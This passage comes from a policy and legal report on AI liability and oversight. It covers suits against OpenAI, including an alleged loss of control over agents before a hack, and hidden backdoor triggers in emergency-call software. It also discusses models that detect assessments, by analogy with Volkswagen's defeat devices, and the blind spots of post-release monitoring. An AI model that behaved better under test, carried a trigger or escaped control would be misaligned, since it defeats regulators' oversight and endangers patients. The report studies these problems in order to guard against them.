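- In March, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Negligence doesn't require a product.
- In April, a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide continue. OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss or pause it because of a related state case, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports.
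- In July, a court let an activist's suit over false AI statements about him proceed against Google (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)), but that is a defamation case.

A California court has grouped many suits against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the title doesn't settle whether product liability law covers chatbots, and developers still dispute that it does. Google argued in May that a chatbot's changing outputs don't suit product liability (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). In October, OpenAI told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product at all (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Florida's own suit against OpenAI includes a strict liability claim (PPC Land's *Florida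 sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)), so a state judge may have to decide the question.

The call software is more likely than a chatbot to count as a product, because its output is a place in a queue and the family objects to a failed function rather than an idea.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two theories, neither of which requires proof of a defective product. It alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading customers and the public about its safeguards. It also alleges a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its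 practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

The California Attorney General's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it could have known was exploitable, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had got out. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

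OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed technical and independent reports. The first point is weak on foreseeability, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every major laboratory has identified. It is stronger on whether OpenAI behaved worse than its competitors. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

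Other plaintiffs have used similar theories. In November, four non-profits sued five AI companies under the same competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Iowa's October suit against OpenAI has a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents. These suits might change how companies test models, but they would not compensate the stroke victim's family.

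### How warnings become evidence

The family's lawyers could use foreseeability as California does. Published research on hidden triggers would show what an expert knew when the call company launched its software, and the company's statement, "We cannot rule out a hidden trigger", would show that the company knew too.

An honest warning therefore helps the family's design claim. But a general warning adds little legal risk, because the published research proves foreseeability anyway and omitting the warning would invite a failure-to-warn claim.

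A specific finding can greatly increase what a company has to pay. If its records show that it launched a model after its testers had found a trigger, a jury may award punitive damages, which punish the defendant beyond compensating the victim. In *Garcia*, Google employees had studied the dangers of Google's chatbot technology, and the judge held that their reports could help to show that Google knew Character's product was defective.

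Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the call company could argue that nobody could have anticipated this trigger.

### Strict liability and the decision to search

Liability rules affect whether a company searches for triggers. Suppose the call company estimates a 5% chance that its software contains a trigger that will cause $50 million in damage. A search costs $300,000 and has a 40% chance of finding such a trigger early enough to fix it cheaply. The search prevents an average of $1 million in damage (5% × $50 million × 40%), so it is worth running.

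If courts excuse triggers that the company didn't know about, the company expects to pay nothing and saves $300,000 by not searching. A negligence rule can correct this if courts treat the failure to run an affordable search as careless, but a jury then has to judge which searches were worthwhile. Strict liability avoids that question because the company pays for harm whether or not it searched. Under that rule, the search saves the company $1 million.

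Support for wider liability is growing in Congress. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. A year later, senators from both parties pressed to make the makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable, arguing that this would give companies more reason to prevent harm, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

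Strict liability doesn't make the search worth its cost in two cases. A company with only $5 million can't lose $50 million, so the search saves it just $100,000. And if families trace only one in five failures to the software, the search saves a wealthy company only $200,000. Searching may even make failures easier to trace, because the results leave a record that families can obtain.

The rule would also hurt careful firms. A small developer could do everything experts recommend and still go bankrupt over a trigger that no search would have found, and open-weight developers might stop publishing models. These are real drawbacks, but without the rule the family would bear the loss.

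### A safe harbour for audited developers

A safe harbour would protect developers from some lawsuits if they passed an independent audit. This would reward openness and give small companies a predictable cost. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 bill, proposed a version without the audit. Developers who published documentation about their models would gain immunity for errors in tools used by professionals such as doctors.

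In the example above, full immunity is worth $2.5 million to the call company, whether or not the audit can find a trigger. The company would therefore choose the cheapest audit that qualifies, and after passing it would have no financial reason to keep looking for triggers.

The Supreme Court has held that federal approval of the riskiest medical devices blocks most state lawsuits over their safety, but that a much lighter clearance procedure generally does not. Approval reviews took regulators an average of 1,200 hours per device, compared with about 20 for clearance. No audit of a language model can yet justify the protection from lawsuits that approval gives, because even a thorough audit can't exclude hidden triggers.

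A narrower safe harbour could protect an audited developer from punitive damages while leaving it liable for compensatory damages. The audit should count only if the auditors also report how often they find triggers planted to test them. A developer that hid a known trigger would lose the protection.

### Compulsory insurance and higher damages

Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of the company with only $5 million. An insurer that must pay the full $50 million gains $1 million from the search, so it has good reason to require one or offer a discount for it. The family also gets paid if the company fails. Federal law already requires nuclear plant operators to carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund, though it also caps their liability.

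Insurers may not want to cover hidden triggers, because they have no record of how often these cause harm, and one date trigger could produce claims from every customer on the same day. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. In July 2026, Claims Journal ran a headline about growing interest in AI exclusions. A strict insurance mandate could therefore keep small companies out of the market, unless the government covered the largest losses.

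Ordinary insurance terms can also give companies a reason not to look for triggers. Applicants usually have to disclose known problems, and a policy may exclude harm from a defect that the company already knew about. A company that finds a trigger just before renewal could lose its cover. A mandate should forbid insurers from cancelling cover because of a trigger that the company reported promptly and was fixing.

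In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts address losses too large to insure by awarding higher damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. Suppose a company and its insurer can pay at most $100 million, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a $2 billion disaster. The expected harm is $2 million, but the expected payment is only $100,000. If a smaller failure with the same cause has a one-in-ten chance of happening, adding $19 million to the damages in that case raises the expected payment by the missing $1.9 million.

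This gives companies a reason to search for dangers so large that bankruptcy would otherwise limit what they pay. But courts would have to estimate probabilities that researchers can't, and could punish a company for a disaster that never happened. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. Punitive damages of $19 million would meet that limit if the smaller case caused $5 million in harm, but the risks of a frontier model could require a far higher multiple. Companies would also have more reason to hide small failures.

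### Protected reports of discovered triggers

A company would be less afraid to search for hidden triggers if reporting what it found didn't automatically strengthen the case against it. Aviation has a similar protection for pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if they report an unintentional safety violation within ten days to a system run by NASA.

American evidence rules give companies only limited protection. In federal court, plaintiffs generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the product was defective. The rule doesn't cover tests the company ran before the injury, which are the kind regulators should encourage.

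If a company promptly reports a hidden trigger to the regulator, a new law could stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence of a defect or as grounds for punitive damages. But this might hide a plaintiff's best evidence, and a company could report a trigger just to keep it out of court. The law should therefore protect the report but not the underlying facts, so that a plaintiff could still obtain the stored model and show a jury how it fails. Protection should end if the company doesn't warn its customers by a fixed deadline, or if it keeps selling the software without a fix or safeguard.

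This protection works best alongside strict liability, under which the company would owe compensation whether or not it knew about the trigger. A report would therefore add little to what the company pays, and finding the trigger early could prevent the death.

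## Checks after approval: lessons from car emissions testing

For about six years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed official emissions tests but exceeded the limits on the road. This is the best-documented case of a product that behaved differently under test, and regulators have had more than ten years to respond to it. Their response helps show what an AI regulator can usefully demand once a product like the emergency-call software is in service.

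### How the cars recognised a test

An emissions laboratory runs a car on rollers while a driver follows a fixed, published speed profile. This makes results comparable, but it also means the manufacturer knows exactly what a test looks like. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the engine computer's software and worked out how Volkswagen used that knowledge.

When the engine started at ordinary temperatures and air pressure, the software treated the drive as a possible test. It then tracked the time and distance driven and compared them with stored profiles, several of which closely matched official test cycles. The software kept the car in its clean mode until the drive no longer fitted any profile, then switched to a mode with weaker emission controls.

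Volkswagen's switch had to avoid mistaking a test for ordinary driving, because that would have exposed the cars. The opposite mistake did Volkswagen little harm, since the car just ran clean for a while. General Motors had relied on the same asymmetry in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the software treated running air conditioning as proof that the car was not being tested. GM paid an $11 million fine.

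In December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating, Volkswagen also improved its software for some Passats by adding a check on the steering wheel. If the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for a second, the software ruled out a test, because nobody steers a car on rollers. This check allowed the stored profiles to be much looser. One profile fitted ten known test cycles, including the one Europe introduced in 2017, so a new laboratory test would not have been enough to catch these cars.

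### How a road test exposed them

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, the researchers used portable equipment and drove one car nearly 4,000 km. Slides by the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), list the award as about $69,387 and include the remark that "serendipity played a major role".

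The study, published in 2014, found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Both cars had passed the roller test at California's laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency later put emissions at up to 40 times the standard (EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*).

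American rules already required manufacturers to check customers' cars, but those checks took place in laboratories, where the software worked as Volkswagen intended. A regulator that repeats its pre-sale tests after sale learns very little about this kind of problem.

After road measurements raised suspicion, Volkswagen first offered technical explanations, then recalled about 500,000 cars for a software repair that California's retests found had fixed little. The agencies made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels without an explanation. This led Volkswagen to admit in September 2015 that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only in certification tests, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports.

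### The ban on defeat devices

Both the United States and the EU had banned defeat devices long before the scandal. The American definition covers a device that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. It has exceptions for conditions that the official test substantially includes, for protecting the vehicle against damage or accident, for starting the engine and for emergency vehicles. The European exceptions are similar.

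Volkswagen broke the ban outright. Other carmakers relied on the exception for protecting the engine to reduce emission controls in cool weather. The ICCT later reviewed tests of European diesels built before road testing began in 2017. It found suspicious emissions in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages, depending on the group.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the exception in December 2020, in case C-693/18. A device that improves emission control during approval tests is a defeat device even if it sometimes does so in normal driving, according to Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021). Preventing wear or clogging in the engine does not justify such a device. A later judgment, summarised in Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, CJEU confirms that an approved environmental association is entitled to challenge*, limits the exception to devices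 strictly necessary to avoid immediate risks of damage or accident. It also lets approved environmental groups challenge a car's approval in court.

The AI Act has no ban of this kind. It would be easy to forbid providers from writing code that detects an assessment, including in filters, routing rules and anything else engineers build around a model. But that ban would not cover a model that learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

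The reasoning in C-693/18 suggests a better rule, because it depends on what the device does during approval. An AI rule could likewise prohibit selling a system that performs materially worse in normal use than in its assessment, whatever the cause. Nobody would have to find the trigger or prove intent. The regulator would, however, need reliable measurements from real use. It would also have to allow for a somewhat higher error rate, which is not a sign of cheating, because live calls are noisier than test calls. If the drafters left this exception vague, AI companies could exploit it as carmakers exploited the exception for engine protection.

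### Declaring every strategy

Carmakers applying for US approval had to list every device that alters emission control in particular conditions, and Volkswagen omitted its own. The EU introduced a similar requirement in 2016. Requiring a declaration doesn't stop a determined liar, but it lets regulators punish a false statement, which is easier than winning a technical dispute.

With cars, an inspector can also check the declaration. Contag and colleagues built a scanner that looked for code comparing a drive with stored time and distance curves. It successfully analysed 924 versions of Volkswagen's engine software, in under two minutes each on average, and flagged 406. People had also written and documented the code. Bosch, which supplied the engine computer, described the switch in its technical sheets as an "acoustic condition", and carmakers set the numbers that controlled it. In Domke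 and Burger's *10 years of Dieselgate*, an engineer who had read dozens of such programs recalls that courts usually considered the "interesting logic" he found to be a defeat device.

A language model may offer neither advantage. Its weights contain no table of curves for an inspector to extract, and an accidental trigger has no author who could declare it. The call company can declare the written parts of its system, such as the "not breathing" rule and any code that treats one centre differently. For the model itself, the company can declare only the differences in behaviour it has found.

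Even when inspectors could read the code, they could not rule out a defeat device. The scanner was built to detect Volkswagen's method and was not designed to find the timer-based one in the Fiat 500X. A carmaker could have switched to a method that no scanner was built to detect, much as someone who plants a trigger can avoid known signatures.

### Testing on the road

Since September 2017, new car models in Europe have had to pass an emissions test on public roads, using portable equipment. The limit for nitrogen oxides was initially a generous 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and later fell to 1.43 times. Diesels approved under this test have generally been far cleaner on the road than their predecessors. The road test changed the cars themselves more than any other reform did, because manufacturers gain much less from software that detects a laboratory test when the car must also be clean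 in traffic.

The method also continued to reveal problems in the United States. In *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, Besch, Chalagalla and Carder measured emissions at 4 to 8 times the standard from 2015 Jeeps in urban and rural driving, and up to about 25 times the standard from Ram pickups on motorways.

The European road tests also apply only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer can still let emissions rise outside them. But conditions vary enough within those ranges that software cannot recognise a test by matching it to a stored profile.

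The equivalent check for the call software is to judge it on live calls. A sample of real traffic contains no signs of a test for the model to detect, provided that nobody marks the sampled calls before the model ranks them. This works well against a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, but poorly against a backdoor triggered by a planted phrase. Volkswagen's excess emissions were present on almost every drive, so fifteen minutes on a motorway could expose them. The planted phrase may occur in only one call in 100,000, so a month of ordinary calls might not expose the backdoor.

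Access is also harder to get. Researchers could borrow or rent a Volkswagen without asking the company, but an emergency centre can't freely share its calls, which contain names, addresses and medical details. The regulator or the centres would have to give vetted evaluators access under confidentiality rules, and the company's contracts should not be able to prevent this.

### Recalls and buyers' rights

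Somebody has to check that a recall has actually repaired the product. Volkswagen's first American recall had already shown this, and its European repair showed it again. Volkswagen updated its European cars with software that used full exhaust recirculation, one of the main controls on nitrogen oxides, only between 15 and 33 °C. Much of Europe is below 15 °C for most of the year. Authorities accepted the update, but in *IR v Volkswagen AG* (2022) the Court of Justice of the European Union treated this "temperature window" as also being a defeat device.

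Since September 2020, the European Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Under the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it (Article 20), and national authorities can order this if the provider does not (Article 79). A software recall can be almost instant, a great advantage over calling half a million cars to garages. But the repair is riskier, because retraining a model on corrected calls can change its behaviour elsewhere, including behaviour nobody is checking.

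In March 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that someone who bought a car with an unlawful defeat device must have a right to compensation from the manufacturer if the device caused them damage. The *Judgment of the Court in Case C-100/21* (2023) explains that a manufacturer gives each buyer a certificate of conformity, which creates a direct link between them. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union interprets right to compensation* reports that, under a later ruling, official approval does not necessarily confirm that a device was lawful, so approval does not settle whether a buyer has a valid claim.

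An emergency centre might try the same argument to recover the cost of replacing unsafe software, a loss that the product liability directive excludes. It could point to the declaration of conformity that the call company signed. But the link between company and buyer is weaker here, because the company keeps the declaration for the authorities instead of issuing one to each buyer, and the AI Act mainly aims to protect people affected by a system. The centre would be safer writing a right to compensation into its contract.

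### What a regulator can require after release

The car reforms suggest a set of continuing duties for AI. Each has a blind spot, and several of the blind spots concern triggers.

| Duty | What it would mean for the call software | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | Store everything the model received, including the date and any records it looked up, with its ranking and version | A failure that nobody looks for |
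| Sampling live traffic | Graders review a share of real calls, chosen after the model has ranked them | Rare triggers |
| Tests that resemble use | Feed recent real calls back through the live system, with the test label where the model cannot read it | Triggers absent from those calls |
| Staged release | Give a new version to a few centres first | Dates after the trial ends |
| Rollback | Keep the previous version ready to run | A trigger that both versions share |
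| Re-assessment | Grade a fresh sample before each update goes live | Whatever the first assessment could have missed |
| Expiry | Approval ends on a fixed date unless the record in service supports renewal | Failures that left no record |

Staged release takes few resources but gives only modest assurance. Running 5% of traffic on a new version for a month covers about 4,200 calls. If none of them produces a dangerous error, the upper bound on the rate of such errors is roughly 0.07%. This would catch a seriously faulty update before it reached every centre.

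Expiry matters more than its row in the table suggests. The self-assessed call software has no certificate to expire, so regulators cannot threaten to refuse renewal, the threat that finally made Volkswagen admit to cheating. Emergency centres could create a similar threat by buying the software on two-year contracts and making renewal depend on the supplier's answers about unexplained failures.

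### Duties and deadlines in current law

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, under a written monitoring plan. Providers must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, which is short for this purpose. If a family first questions a death after eight months, the record of the call that explains it may be gone. A centre should therefore keep the full record of any low-ranked call where the patient died or was seriously harmed.

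Article 73 covers serious incidents, including deaths to which a system contributed even indirectly. Other laws have their own deadlines.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | Makers of digital products | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report later |
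| EU Code of Practice, for Article 55 | Frontier developers that sign | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

These reporting deadlines start to run when the company learns of the incident or, under some of the rules, has good reason to suspect one. If the centre records a wrong ranking as an ordinary mistake, no deadline starts to run. Regulators should therefore ask how a company decides which errors to investigate, as well as whether it reported on time.

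The laws also leave gaps. If the call software's design had not changed since launch, Articles 72 and 73, like the AI Act's other high-risk duties, would not yet bind the company when the man with the stroke died. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty covers products already on sale. It would apply, but only if there was reliable evidence that an attacker had used the trigger or a severe security incident had occurred. An accidental trigger that killed him would meet neither condition. The two American statutes do not apply to the call company.

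Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later study of the cause. The company can still protect callers by taking the faulty version out of service.

### What monitoring would catch

Suppose the software's ordinary faults cause 100 dangerous errors in a million calls a year, which is within the 0.03% bound from its 10,000 clean tests. The company monitors it in two ways. Graders review a random 1% of calls, or 10,000 a year. The centres also compare every low ranking with what the ambulance crew found. This comparison flags 80% of dangerous errors, or about 80 of the 100 ordinary ones each year.

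| What happens | Extra dangerous errors | Chance that the 1% sample includes one | Flags from crews' findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant fault in one call in 1,000 | 1,000 in a year | Almost certain, after about five weeks on average | About two a day |
| A trigger phrase that occurs naturally | 10 in a year | 10% | About 8, spread over the year |
| An attacker adds the phrase to 50 urgent calls in a day | 50 | 39% | About 40 |
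| A date trigger ruins one day's rankings | 100 | 63% | About 80 |
| An attacker uses the phrase once | 1 | 1% | 1 at most |

The crews' findings are much more informative than the random sample because they cover every call. Forty flags from one day would stand out when the usual rate is one every four or five days. The company can also improve its sample without reviewing more calls by drawing it only from calls ranked near the bottom, where dangerous errors are. If those calls make up a fifth of traffic, 10,000 reviews cover 5% of them, and the chance of including at least one of the attacker's 50 calls rises from 39% to 92%.

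Faster detection protects more patients. On the day of a date trigger, about 100 life-threatening calls come in, or roughly four an hour. If dispatchers notice that the rankings are disordered and stop using them within an hour, about four patients will have been put at risk, compared with about 100 if the company learns of the problem from the crews' reports the next morning.

This kind of monitoring relies on accumulating cases, so it cannot detect a trigger that is used only once. The review will probably flag the call, but it will be one of about 81 flags that year, and nothing will distinguish it from an ordinary mistake. The patient may be dead by then, and an attacker who wanted to harm one particular person has no reason to use the phrase again.

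A flagged call gives investigators an input that contains the trigger, which no tester had before launch. They can replay it with small changes, as the family's expert would in the stroke case. Replaying 81 calls a year would take little computing, so a regulator could reasonably require it for every flag. The replay must reproduce everything the model received, so if the trigger is a date, the software's clock has to be set back. A trigger that works only 7% of the time needs about 41 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again.

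Protecting the patient in that single call requires a check before the ambulance is assigned. The company could use a second system, built on an unrelated model, to rank every call as well, and ask a dispatcher to decide when the two systems seriously disagree. If they disagree on 0.5% of calls, dispatchers would make about 14 extra decisions a day across all the centres. This check would help only if the second model did not share the trigger, but nobody would need to have seen the trigger before.

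### Who controls the updates

A supplier must be able to change a product after sale to repair it quickly, and a buyer may see that ability as a danger. A US appeals court accepted this view in September 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department then excluded Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 procurement security law.

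The court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing military functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department's reasons included the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department could not use systems "trapped in amber".

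The court did not find that Claude contains a hidden trigger. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions and held that the statute requires no bad motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at subversive and deceptive acts and did not reach a contractor that openly enforces its terms. CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's broad reading creates uncertainty for any company that sells technology to the government.

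Her reading of a law about sabotage seems the better one, and the decision may not last. In August, a federal court in California set aside a parallel designation under a different statute. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely.

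The majority's technical point applies to every supplier that retrains its model, however the legal argument is resolved. An update process that delivers repairs could also deliver a trigger, whether from the supplier, a dishonest employee or an intruder. Refusing all updates would block that route but leave every known fault in place.

An emergency centre can instead share control of updates with the company. The company builds and signs each update, and the centre installs it only after testing it on its own recorded calls, which the company has never seen. That check might take a week, during which the old version would handle about 19,000 calls across all the centres. In an emergency, the company could be allowed to switch a centre back to a version the centre has already approved, but not to install a new one remotely.

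Switching back does not help if the trigger came with the original download. The centre therefore also needs enough trained call-takers to rank the queue without the model, and it should have them practise doing so.
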